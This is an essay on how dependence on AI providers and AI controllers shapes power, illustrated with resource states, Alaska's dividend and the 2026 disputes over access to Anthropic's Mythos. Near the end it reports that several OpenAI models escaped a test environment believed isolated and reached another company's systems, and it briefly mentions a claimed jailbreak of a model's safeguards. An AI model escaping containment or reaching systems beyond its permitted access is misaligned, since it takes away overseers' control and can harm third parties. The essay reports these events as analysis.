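Rulers of oil states still need people to guard them and run their offices, even if few people pump the oil. Bahrain's rulers had many police and soldiers of their own in 2011 and still accepted help from abroad. A controller with reliable AI guards and clerks could do without most of these people, so it could probably become more independent than the rulers of oil states are.

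Rulers of oil states also depend on the outsiders who buy their oil. A fall in the world price can empty the treasury, and foreign governments can impose sanctions or withdraw military protection. Kuwait's rulers regained their country in 1991 only because a foreign coalition drove out the Iraqi army. This dependence is often a weak check on rulers, because buyers have usually cared more about a steady supply of oil than about the rights of the country's people. But an AI provider that made everything it needed within its own territory would not have even this dependence on outsiders.

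Roughly two-thirds of Kuwait's residents are foreigners, as are nearly nine in ten in the Emirates. They do most of the private-sector work, receive few of the benefits that citizens get, and can lose the right to stay. Studies of whether oil money keeps the population quiet in these countries often leave out foreigners, even though they are the majority.

The same thing could happen in Kelby if the controller decided who counted as a resident. Suppose it sets aside 400,000 credits a year for the town's 40,000 residents, or 10 each. If it removed 10,000 people from the list without changing the total, everyone else would get about 13.3. The controller would save nothing, but the remaining 30,000 residents would have a reason to accept the decision. If the electrician were among them, he would get a third more credits, but he could lose them all if the controller shortened the list again.

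## Can a promised income bind the one who pays it?

Kelby's controller could promise never to shorten the list of residents again and write that promise into the town charter. Whether anyone should believe the promise depends on what the controller would lose by breaking it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson built a theory of democracy on this commitment problem, most fully in their 2006 book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*. They argue that elites who face a revolt often can't buy it off with promises, because everyone expects them to stop paying once the danger has passed.

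A two-year example shows why residents might not believe a promised income. Suppose the controller takes in 100 credits a year. The residents could overthrow it this year, but next year automated guards will arrive and make revolt impossible. If the residents revolted now, the damage would leave them with 60 credits a year. The controller offers them 65 this year and 65 next year. That is more than they would get by revolting, and the controller would keep 35 a year instead of nothing. But once it has the guards, it will gain by paying nothing, and the residents know this. They therefore expect only 65 credits from the offer, compared with 120 over two years from a revolt. Even if the controller handed over its whole income this year, they would get only 100. They revolt, and both sides end up worse off than if the residents had been able to trust the promise.

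If revolt would bring only 40 credits a year, the controller could prevent it by paying 80 now, but only because the example stops after two years. Over twenty years, a revolt that brought only 6 credits a year would be worth 120, again more than the controller could pay at once.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, elites can escape this problem by giving people the vote, so that the people decide on later payments. If elites expect the threat of revolt to keep returning, they have a reason to keep paying and may not need to extend the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this helps explain why Bismarck's Germany, which had a strong socialist movement, built a welfare state before it became a democracy. In Kelby, a vote on next year's budget would help only if the guards enforced the result.

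Fear of revolt can't fully explain why governments pay, though. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026) argues that elites redistribute exactly as much as the threat of revolution requires. Yet in its own data, the United States and Finland have almost the same income inequality before taxes and benefits, 0.505 and 0.512 on a scale from 0 to 1. After taxes and benefits, inequality is 0.395 in the United States and 0.273 in Finland. It seems unlikely that the threat of revolution was that much greater in Finland.

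### A court that can punish its ruler

Rulers have a similar problem with their supporters, whom they need most before they win power and have most reason to cheat afterwards. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a court can solve this problem, because supporters who meet there regularly can find out whom the ruler has cheated and turn against him together. At Versailles, however, courtiers mostly competed with one another.

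In Myerson's model, a ruler collects revenue and faces challengers who arrive at random. He needs captains, who will fight for him only if they expect enough pay afterwards. In one numerical example, revenue is 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, and everyone discounts future income at 5% a year. Competition leads each side to recruit 30 captains, who each need 2.5 a year. Their pay totals 75, so the ruler keeps 15.

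Once he has won, he could stop paying them and keep all 90 until the next challenger arrived and found him undefended. That would be worth

90/(0.05 + 0.2) = 360.

If he goes on paying, he keeps only 15 a year but wins half his battles, which is worth

15/(0.05 + 0.2 × ½) = 100.

A leader who could cheat his captains and keep power would do so, and captains who foresaw this would never join him. But if they can depose him as soon as he cheats one of them, he gains nothing by cheating, so he pays. Accepting a court that can remove him therefore lets him recruit an army he otherwise could not.

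| Kind of ruler | What happens when he cheats a captain | Largest rival force he can recruit against |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute ruler | Only that captain stops supporting him | About 12 captains |
| Ruler with a weak court | All the captains refuse to fight the next challenger | About 16 captains |
| Ruler with a strong court | The captains depose him at once | About 38 captains |

Competition for favour, like that at Versailles, could weaken this kind of check. Myerson notes that tyrants such as Stalin and Ivan the Terrible abused their courtiers by spreading suspicion, which stopped the courtiers from acting together. A housing officer who encouraged Kelby's engineers to inform on each other would get some of the same protection.

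### Who would sit in Kelby's court?

Myerson's court mainly protects its members. A ruler can keep the courtiers' trust while cheating people they consider outsiders. The members may also want to keep the court small. When the captains in Myerson's example share the revenue equally, they settle on a group of 18 instead of 30. If ten engineers could remove Kelby's controller, they would have little reason to admit the retired electrician.

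The electrician might still benefit from the engineers' presence. Myerson suggests that constitutions get much of their force from supporters who treat a breach as a warning about how the leader will treat them. If the controller had sworn for years to follow the payment rule and then cut the electrician's credit, the engineers might worry about their own contracts, but they might also conclude that the controller cheats only people it doesn't need.

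Giving residents a council would not be enough. Meng's *Accessing the State* argues that institutions constrain dictators only when they give other members of the elite real access to the state, which makes them potential challengers. By that standard, a monthly advisory meeting in the harbour hall would not bind the controller, but sharing control of the guards with a resident might.

If the controller needed no human supporters, only outsiders, such as lenders, might be able to punish it. The Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power* describes how the English Crown could borrow much more, and far more cheaply, once lenders were certain it would repay. A controller that wanted to borrow would have a similar reason to accept limits. But its lenders would care about their own repayments, and might even welcome a cut in the residents' credit.

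Myerson's argument is difficult to apply to AI mainly because it assumes that every regime eventually faces a challenge it can survive only with willing human help. Obedient machines would fight without a promise of future pay. A controller might not need people for information either. Egorov and Sonin (2024) observe that even extreme dictators have to keep track of their subjects' changing needs, but a provider that ran the clinic, the school and the ferry would already know a great deal about the people who depended on it.

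### Alaska's dividend formula

Alaska shows how well a payment rule holds under an elected government. Voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to put at least a quarter of the state's oil royalties and similar revenue into the Permanent Fund. Politicians can't spend the fund's principal unless voters change the constitution. The legislature decided in 1980 to pay residents a dividend from the fund's income, with more for people who had lived in Alaska longer. The US Supreme Court ruled that this violated the right to equal treatment, so the first dividends, paid in 1982, were $1,000 for everyone.

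State law sets the dividend by adding up the fund's net income over five years, taking 21% of the total, and dividing half of that among eligible residents. If the fund earned $3 billion a year and 630,000 people qualified, each would get $2,500.

The legislature approved the usual amount in 2016, an estimated $1.362 billion, but Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. Residents received $1,022 each, compared with $2,072 a year earlier. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters vote, but it met in July and never voted on it. Walker defended the cut as necessary to ensure future dividends (Associated Press, 2017). A controller could say the same thing, and residents would need to see its accounts to judge whether it was true.

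A state senator, Bill Wielechowski, and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the formula to operate automatically, without a yearly decision that a governor could veto. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). It held that the constitution protected the principal but not the dividend, which "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". The formula had looked like a promise for more than thirty years, but it did not oblige the legislature or the governor to pay the dividend.

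Politicians have bargained over the amount ever since. In 2022 the state Senate voted for $5,500 per person, and negotiators then agreed on $3,850, according to the Peninsula Clarion's *After House balks at bigger figure, budget OK'd with $3,200 payout*. Part of that sum was to come from the state's savings, but the House fell one vote short of the three-quarters needed to spend them. The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* shows that residents received $3,284. By 2025 the payment was down to $1,000, although Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed about $3,900. KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reported that this was the smallest dividend in the state's history after inflation, worth less than even the $331 paid in 1984.

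Alaska's dividend formula would have given each resident about $3,800 in 2026, at a cost of nearly $2.5 billion. *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500 PFD* (Smith, 2026) reports that the House instead voted 21 to 19 for a budget with a $1,500 dividend and more money for schools and other services. *$1,200 PFDs coming beginning Oct. 1* (Cordova Times, 2026) reports a final dividend of $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs, for nearly 600,000 people.

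| Year | Paid to each resident | Amount under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | $2,072 |
| 2016 | $1,022 | About twice as much |
| 2019 | $1,606 | About $2,910 |
| 2026 | $1,200, including energy relief | About $3,800 |

Keithley (2026), who campaigns for full dividends, says in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* that every payment since 2016 has been below the amount set by the formula. Keithley estimates that the shortfall for a family of four in 2019 was more than $5,200.

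Alaska has no income tax or state sales tax, and the fund supplies more than 60% of its general budget, so money paid out as dividends is not available for schools and police. Cutting the dividend by $1,000 costs a rich person and a poor person the same amount, while an income tax would take more from the rich. Better-off Alaskans therefore have a reason to prefer the cut, and they may have more influence over the decision.

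Still, Alaska has paid a dividend every year since 1982. Elections seem to have protected it from being abolished much better than from being cut. In November 2026 voters elected the Democrat Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins to succeed Dunleavy as governor (Bickerton, 2026, *Democrat wins Alaska governor race without ranked-choice runoff*). The legislature will still have to approve the money for whatever he proposes. Unlike Kelby's electrician, most Alaskans have other income, so they can manage a year when the dividend is small.

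### Inflation in Iran and taxpayers in Norway

Iran's government reduced a promised income without having to announce a cut. In December 2010 it sharply raised the prices of energy and bread and began paying almost everyone 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45, in compensation. It left the amount unchanged for more than a decade while prices rose. At 30% inflation, which Iran exceeded in some of those years, a fixed payment loses half its value in about two years and eight months. By 2015 the transfer bought less than half of what it had at first.

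The government may not have planned for inflation to erode the transfers, since sanctions and its own economic policies both contributed to it. But inflation spared the government from taking the money away openly, which was much harder. When officials asked better-off families to give up their transfers in 2014, the great majority applied to keep them.

Ova's model may explain why gradual losses cause less resistance. People in the model revolt only after a sharp fall in living standards, and they get used to half of any loss within 1.4 to 3.1 years. If a loss is eight times the minimum needed to provoke a revolt, people's sense of it takes three of these periods, or roughly four to nine years, to fade to that minimum. A loss that builds up slowly may never reach the minimum. Iran's experience partly fits this, because a sudden rise in petrol prices in November 2019 set off protests across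 the country.

Growiec and colleagues favour an AI dividend in the form of a basic income that rises with income from capital, which would avoid this problem. But someone has to calculate the income from capital, and in Kelby it would probably be the provider.

Norway pays its citizens no oil dividend. The state owns a fund that the central bank invests entirely abroad, and the government aims to spend only the fund's expected return after inflation, currently about 3% a year. This money goes into the ordinary budget with tax revenue. The spending limit is a guideline that parliament can set aside, as it did during the pandemic in 2020, so it is legally no stronger than Alaska's formula.

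But Norwegians still pay for most of the budget through taxes on income, spending and business, so the government needs them to keep working. This need may matter less than the honest government Norway had before it found oil. Still, if a fund paid for everything, the government would no longer need its citizens to work, even if they owned the fund on paper.

### What protected the money

Each of the three countries relied on more than one safeguard, and some safeguards protected the fund better than they protected the people who expected money from it.

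| Safeguard | Alaska | Iran | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Protects the principal but not the dividend | Did not keep payments in line with prices | Spending limit is only a guideline |
| Judges | Independent, but ruled that the formula wasn't binding | Offered little protection against the government | Independent, but citizens have no personal share to claim |
| Votes | Kept the dividend going but not its size | Weak, because unelected authorities limit voters' choices | Strong, through parliament |
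| Taxpayers | Few state taxes on residents | Oil income reduced the need for taxes | Supply most of the budget |
| Equal, visible payments | One yearly figure that everyone can compare | A constant figure that hid the loss | No individual payments |
| Separate ownership | State fund with protected principal | No separate fund for the transfers | State fund invested abroad |

Equal payments helped Alaskans notice the 2016 cut, because everyone could compare the same two numbers. They helped Iranians much less, because the amount never changed and each family had to work out what it could still buy. Kelby's council could publish the price of a basic basket of goods next to the monthly credit, which would make it easier to see when the credit is gradually losing value.

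### When the provider also runs the police

These safeguards depend on people who can refuse an order, spread news or give independent advice. A provider that supplied Kelby's police, information and lawyers could weaken several of the safeguards at once.

Dragu and Polborn (2021) explain that human officials who fear punishment after a ruler falls will put less effort into illegal orders, which can make obeying the law worthwhile for the ruler. Suppose a lawful policy is worth 60 credits to the controller and an illegal one is worth 100. If human police carry out 90% of the lawful policy but only 40% of the illegal one, the controller gets 54 credits from the lawful policy and 40 from the illegal one. With AI police that carried out both in full, it would get 60 and 100. Written law would then constrain the controller only if the AI refused illegal orders and the controller couldn't retrain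 it.

Votes would have the same weakness, because someone has to make the loser leave office. People would already have lost the influence they had as taxpayers if the provider's machines earned all the income.

Equal payments would be less useful to residents if the provider controlled information. In Ova's model, people join a protest when they see a public signal and know that others have seen it too. Personalised feeds can leave a million people with the same grievance and no idea how many others share it. If the provider replaced Kelby's monthly credit with a different amount for each household and explained every cut in a private message, residents would have no common figure to protest about, though neighbours could still compare their balances at the harbour. The model doesn't show that personalised media prevent protest in practice. Protesters in several Arab countries used social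 media to organise in 2011, but the rulers they wanted to remove didn't own those services.

Legal advice matters because people can disagree in good faith about what a promise means. In 1980 Alaska's attorney general thought the legislature could probably make the dividend automatic. Three years later, the state's lawyers advised that paying it without a yearly decision might be unconstitutional. Wielechowski represented himself and lost, but he got a hearing and made the state defend its interpretation. If every resident of Kelby got legal advice from the provider, they might hear only the interpretation that saved it money, and a case like his might never reach a judge.

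Separate ownership would probably survive best if the assets were outside the provider's control. Kelby's residents could own shares in companies elsewhere, with a foreign bank holding the shares and sending them the income. They would still receive this income if the provider canceled their monthly credit. But if the provider were the only seller in town, it could raise its prices until the residents were no better off. They would need a way to spend the money elsewhere, which the provider might be able to prevent because it pilots the ferry.

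## How do governments and firms behave when an AI company can cut them off?

In 2026, many banks and governments wanted an AI model that one company could refuse them, and in June the US government made that company withdraw its best models from everyone. These events are early evidence of how people behave when they are partly dependent on an AI company. No town gets its food from a single AI company yet, and the organisations involved had money, lawyers and other suppliers, so these events can't show what a household in Kelby would do without any alternative.

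Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in early April but considered it too dangerous to release to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A bank with access to it could repair its own weaknesses before criminals with a similar model found them.

### Asking Anthropic for access

Anthropic shared the model with selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, the programme began with 12 partners, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, and 40 organisations had access in all. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so at least some of that use was free.

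Other organisations soon asked to join. O'Donoghue reports in *UK banks seek access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* that they included Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest. An executive at a large bank told the Financial Times that the bank was "speaking to Anthropic to get a look at this model", a remark also published in The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026).

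Banks had something to offer in return. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), BNY, an American bank, tested new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its chief executive, Robin Vince, said the AI companies wanted feedback and real-world testing. An exchange like this is closer to ordinary business than to the contests for favour that the court view predicts.

The US government wanted access to Anthropic's Mythos model even though it had been fighting the company for months. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) traces the dispute to failed talks about how the Pentagon could use Anthropic's AI in classified settings. The government then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which it usually does only to foreign adversaries, and the White House considered removing Anthropic from government systems entirely. But once Mythos came out, agencies started testing it. Bloomberg's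 *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Trump administration officials on 17 April, and that the officials were seeking wider access to the model.

### A promise that Anthropic couldn't keep

The day before that meeting, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe said that British financial institutions would get Mythos "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Later in April the White House told Anthropic that it opposed giving the model to about 70 more organisations. Its reasons were security and a possible shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic denied that it was short of computing power.

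British banks still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model at the end of May. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, thought Anthropic was willing to let them try it, according to *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* (Milliken, 2026). He blamed a delay in the company's dealings with the US administration, and said he couldn't explain why the process differed from one AI company to another.

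Anthropic may have intended to keep its promise, but it needed the government's cooperation. A resident of Kelby would be in the banks' position if the housing officer promised her a house but the board could overrule him. Pleasing him would then get her nothing unless the board agreed.

### OpenAI's rival model

In early June OpenAI gave nine major British banks access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model that also looks for weaknesses in software. FStech's *UK banks gain access to OpenAI cybersecurity tool*, which draws on BBC reporting, names Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide among them and adds that NatWest and Santander had access through existing agreements. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now works for OpenAI, said the company didn't want to keep the model to itself, although only approved organisations could use it.

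OpenAI's GPT-5.5 seems to have been nearly as good as Anthropic's Mythos. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had both attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 2, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). That difference could easily be luck. Anthropic had expected other companies to need six to 18 months to catch up, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), but it had a close competitor within weeks. Anthropic maintained that Mythos was more capable and called for more caution.

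A good alternative limits what a supplier can demand. Suppose a bank values Mythos at 100 credits and OpenAI's model at 80. It would give up at most 20 credits to have Mythos instead, but with no alternative it might give up almost 100.

The European Commission was in a similar position. On 1 July its spokesperson said that it hoped to intensify talks with Anthropic about Mythos and had GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. He also said that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation" in technology talks with the United States. A government with no other model might have found that harder to say.

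### Anthropic's criteria

On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would extend Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and organisations whose software many others rely on. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that new members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and that a successful attack on the software they maintained could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

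Anthropic didn't release the model more widely because it had no safeguards reliable enough to prevent misuse, and it knew of no other developer that did. It still thought hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need tools like this. The original partners had already found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, so organisations without access were at a disadvantage.

The criteria were based on security need but left Anthropic a lot of discretion. The announcement included no ranking method and no right of appeal. A rejected applicant whose failure would affect 90 million people had no way of knowing how close it had come to being accepted.

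### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was built on Mythos 5, a more capable system for cybersecurity work, and had safeguards against misuse. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality in time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the United States had never applied export controls to an AI model, as opposed to the chips that train it.

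According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government believed someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed exposed only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that recalling models for such a narrow weakness would stop nearly all new releases if the government treated every company the same way. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a clear and fair process set by law.

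The administration worried that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse powerful models, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). That is a serious reason to restrict access, but it doesn't explain why the order also covered people in allied countries.

Schneider (2026) reports in *Emergency Pod* that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, apparently helped trigger the order. Amazon was one of Glasswing's launch partners, so a company that already had access to Mythos may have influenced whether others could use it. But a security warning would be a good reason to call, so this is weak evidence of favouritism.

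Carvalho had warned that AI companies might discipline outsiders by denying them access, but here a government forced a company to cut off its own customers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), an August study from the University of Surrey, reports that some businesses had built the models into their daily work and had to stop in the middle of tasks. Customers on different cloud platforms lost the models at the same time because the order applied to Anthropic itself, so having several cloud suppliers didn't help if they all sold the same model.

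### How access returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions that officials called "trusted", including major companies and government agencies. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) first reported the release. The government also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. On the same day, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Only a small group of vetted partners could use that model, and OpenAI gave the authorities the partners' details.

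The Commerce Department lifted its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to cooperate with the government and to look for security risks and deal with them before they caused harm, according to DW. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported. The department kept the power to restrict access again.

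Lifting the controls didn't immediately give British banks access to Mythos. In mid-July, *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call* (Seers) quoted Harriet Rees, whom the British finance ministry had appointed to promote AI in banking. Rees said very few banks in Britain had the model, and these were mainly the British operations of American lenders. Anthropic said it had begun supplying Mythos 5 outside the United States and was still coordinating with the US government.

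### Need, nationality or political standing?

The basis for granting access changed several times in three months.

| Date | Who decided | Who was to have access | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | About 40 organisations, mostly American technology firms | Anthropic's choice of partners for defensive work |
| 2 June | Anthropic, after working with the US government | About 150 more organisations | How much harm an attack could cause |
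| 12 June | Commerce Department | US nationals only, but in practice nobody | Nationality |
| 26 June | Commerce Department | More than 100 American organisations, for Mythos 5 | Nationality and official trust |
| 30 June | Commerce Department | The public for Fable, selected organisations for Mythos | Anthropic's security commitments |

Security need fits Anthropic's June criteria well, but it can't explain the order that followed. A hospital in Canada and one in Ohio have much the same reason to find flaws in their software, but on 26 June only an American institution could hope to get Mythos. Nationality may also help explain what happened to the banks in Britain. A British bank and the London office of an American bank face many of the same criminals, but the American bank may have got access through its head office.

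Some evidence suggests that political standing mattered. Anthropic was in open conflict with the Pentagon, and its plan to supply British banks stalled while OpenAI supplied them with a model that had performed almost as well in tests. Bailey noticed the difference and couldn't explain it. But the government restricted OpenAI's next model in June, so hostility to Anthropic can't be the whole explanation. Woodward and Rogoyski stress that the government published no criteria for the 12 June order. Without published criteria, a company can't easily tell whether officials have a security concern or a grudge, and either way it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

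### Anthropic needed permission too

Anthropic's customers needed its permission to use Mythos, and Anthropic needed the government's permission to supply them. The board and the AI system in Kelby raised the question of which would prevail if they disagreed. When Anthropic and the government disagreed in June, the government prevailed. Anthropic objected publicly but obeyed within hours. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations concludes that the government, not the companies, will now decide which models are too dangerous.

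Foreign governments therefore had to deal with Washington as well as with Anthropic. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, told Axios that the United States should include "trusted partners and strategic partners" in the process instead of imposing controls on them. The EU and several European governments had just joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies for AI, while the United States was still restricting their access to its best models. The United Arab Emirates went further in an earlier partnership, accepting American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to stay close to the leading technology, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

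These bargains are between governments, but as at a royal court, those who want access offer loyalty and useful services to a controller who can change the terms later. Bailey's best contact might have been someone at Anthropic in April and someone at the Commerce Department by June. A person who knew both would have been valuable as a broker.

The dependence was mutual. The White House became friendlier to Anthropic in April because it wanted Mythos. Like the French nobles whom Louis XIV needed as officers, Anthropic had something the government valued, which gave it some protection, although it still lost the argument in June. American AI companies also earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, so they have good commercial reasons not to cut off foreign customers, but the June order overrode those reasons.

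Large customers also felt free to complain. JPMorgan was one of the first organisations to receive Mythos. In December its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, compared paying AI companies for protection against AI to "buying a fire extinguisher from the arsonists", according to PYMNTS's *Banks Grow Weary Over Cost of AI-Powered Threat Protections* (2026). Customers who depend completely on a supplier's goodwill rarely criticise it so openly, but JPMorgan could go to another supplier, and AI companies want its business.

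### Models that never leave the company

As Hadshar notes, AI companies already use some models internally without releasing them. Customers would have less bargaining power if companies did this with their best models. A withheld model can still do harm. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which several of its most capable models escaped a test environment it had believed was isolated and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

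An AI company may have good reasons to withhold a dangerous model, but doing so would also make its customers more dependent on it. If Anthropic and OpenAI both reserved their strongest models for internal use, a bank could use the competition between them to bargain only for second-best models. It might instead ask one of the companies to use an internal model on its behalf, for example to check the bank's software. The company could then decide case by case whom to help, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it had treated a rival bank better.

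If an AI company kept its best models internal, the world would move somewhat closer to Hadshar's scenario, in which well-connected people use the most advanced AI and everyone else gets limited versions. It would still be far from Kelby, because customers could keep using public models for most things. The effect of the restriction would depend on the gap between the public and internal models, which outsiders would have trouble measuring.

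### What dependent states propose to do

Governments outside the United States and China can't easily replace the leading models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, and that no other country has a credible path to an independent frontier model. They recommend partial protections instead, including guaranteed access, machines under national control, open-weight models and capacity that several countries share.

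A guarantee would have to come from the US government as well as the company, since Anthropic could not on its own keep its promise to British banks. Even then, other countries might not fully trust it. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States could deny its allies GPS in a crisis, and that possibility was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

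Open-weight models offer a fallback to countries that have the machines to run them. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that those machines cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars, far less than competing at the frontier. If a country estimates a 10% chance each year of a cut-off that would cost it $2 billion, a fallback that would prevent half of that loss is worth up to $100 million a year.

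How much loss it would prevent depends on the task. Sorting through security alerts doesn't need the best model, but defending against advanced attacks might. British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, on a simulated 32-step network attack. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In another test, it produced the most serious kind of exploit on none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged about 20. These tests measure attacking skill, but defenders need much the same skill to find weaknesses before attackers do.

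Countries could also pool their money and computing power. The European Union plans four or five AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each, which together would have fewer than the 550,000 at SpaceX's Colossus 2. Sharing these data centres could give Europeans more control over how they use AI, but the centres would run on imported chips, so Europeans would still depend on American suppliers.

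Rees wants Britain to develop its own models and build relationships with AI companies in France and China. Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds, her fellow appointee, suggests that British regulators designate AI companies as critical suppliers to the financial sector. The regulators could then examine how reliable those companies are, but they couldn't cancel an order from Washington. Some customers haven't waited for their governments. CEPA, a think tank, reports that European and Asian customers responded to the June ban by considering suppliers they expected to be less erratic.

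Governments may restrict open models too. In July the United States was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and technology companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta publicly defended open models. Woodward and Rogoyski add that China could withhold its future models. They advise countries to keep lawfully obtained copies of good open models and the capacity to run them, because later ones may not be available to download.

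## Would people court an AI that makes the decisions itself?

Organisations that wanted Anthropic's Mythos model knew whom to lobby, first at the company and later in Washington. Kelby's residents might have nobody to lobby if the board had stopped meeting and the AI system alone decided who got a house on the hill, with no official able to overrule it.

In some ways the AI could be a better judge than the housing officer. It could apply one rule to all 40,000 residents and hear each of them out. It would have no relatives who needed a flat, and praise and dinner invitations might not affect it. Brokers who sold introductions would lose their business, because everyone would already have access.

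But with only forty houses on the hill, the AI still has to prefer some residents to others, and people will gain by appearing to have the qualities it favours. They will try to look public-spirited if it favours civic service, or needy if it favours need. A lottery would avoid this, but the AI would then have no say in who got the houses. Even an impartial AI would set off Tullock's contest if applicants could raise their scores through effort.

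### How people respond to a known rule

Computer scientists study this problem as *strategic classification*. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt and colleagues (2015) describe a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and the Contestant can respond by changing the information he submits. Both players know how much money or effort each change takes. The Contestant wants to be accepted while spending as little of either as possible, and the Jury wants to judge him on his original information.

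*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes two ways people can respond to such a rule, gaming and improvement. Gaming changes the judge's prediction without changing the quality the judge cares about, while improvement changes that quality.

Suppose Kelby's AI gives a workshop worth 30 credits to every resident with a civic service score of at least 70 out of 100. Earning one point through real service takes 2 credits' worth of effort. Making the record look one point better, with staged photographs and letters from friends, takes 1 credit's worth. Residents who fall short of 70 will improve their records rather than do more service, as long as the effort is worth no more than 30 credits in total.

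They will all choose appearance. Anyone with a true score of 40 or more can reach 70 for 30 credits or less, so the AI gives workshops to many people whose true scores are below 70, and the town gets no extra service. The AI could raise the threshold to 100. Only people with a true score of at least 70, the intended recipients, would then find it worth applying. But they would have to exaggerate too, and a resident with a true score of 70 would spend as much on exaggerating as the workshop is worth.

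Inspections would work better. If they raised the cost of faking a point to 3 credits, residents with true scores from 55 to 69 would do more real service, because it would cost less than faking.

| Threshold | Cost of faking a point | Cost of earning a point | True score of those who get a workshop | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1 | 2 | 40 or more | Those below 70 fake the difference |
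| 100 | 1 | 2 | 70 or more | Nearly all exaggerate |
| 70 | 3 | 2 | 55 or more | Those below 70 do more real service |

The AI could build as many workshops as it liked, but not as many hill houses. Whenever more than forty people qualified for a house, the threshold would have to rise, and residents would be back in a contest like Tullock's.

Stopping all gaming could hurt people who deserve to win. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) considers qualified people whose records are too poor to get them accepted, even though accepting them would benefit the judge. Its model encourages unqualified people to improve while leaving qualified people free to manipulate their records. The retired electrician may have mended her neighbours' heating for years without anyone recording it. A few letters from friends, even exaggerated ones, might make her score more accurate.

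A judge that doesn't know at first which features matter can also learn from how people respond, which is the case *Gaming Helps!* (2020) studies. If Kelby's residents attend more meetings and nothing gets better, but the beach does get cleaner when they spend more hours cleaning it, the AI can stop counting meetings. A system that ran the whole town would see these results quickly.

Another option is to keep the rule secret. Hardt and colleagues note that operators of credit scoring and similar systems often justify secrecy by saying that people could game a known rule. But residents couldn't check whether the AI had followed a secret rule, and they might try to please the AI anyway.

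### Guessing what the AI wants

People change how they present themselves to an AI even when nobody has told them what it rewards. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. Those who expected an AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than those who expected a human, apparently because they believed that AI values analysis.

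The researchers first tested this on the freelancing site Upwork, where 278 people applied for a real job planning an event. On a scale from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical), applicants rated themselves 4.41 on average if they expected an AI to assess them and 4.02 if they expected a human. Upwork didn't allow fully random assignment, but controlled experiments gave similar results. The effect ranged from 0.22 to 0.72 standard deviations in four replications.

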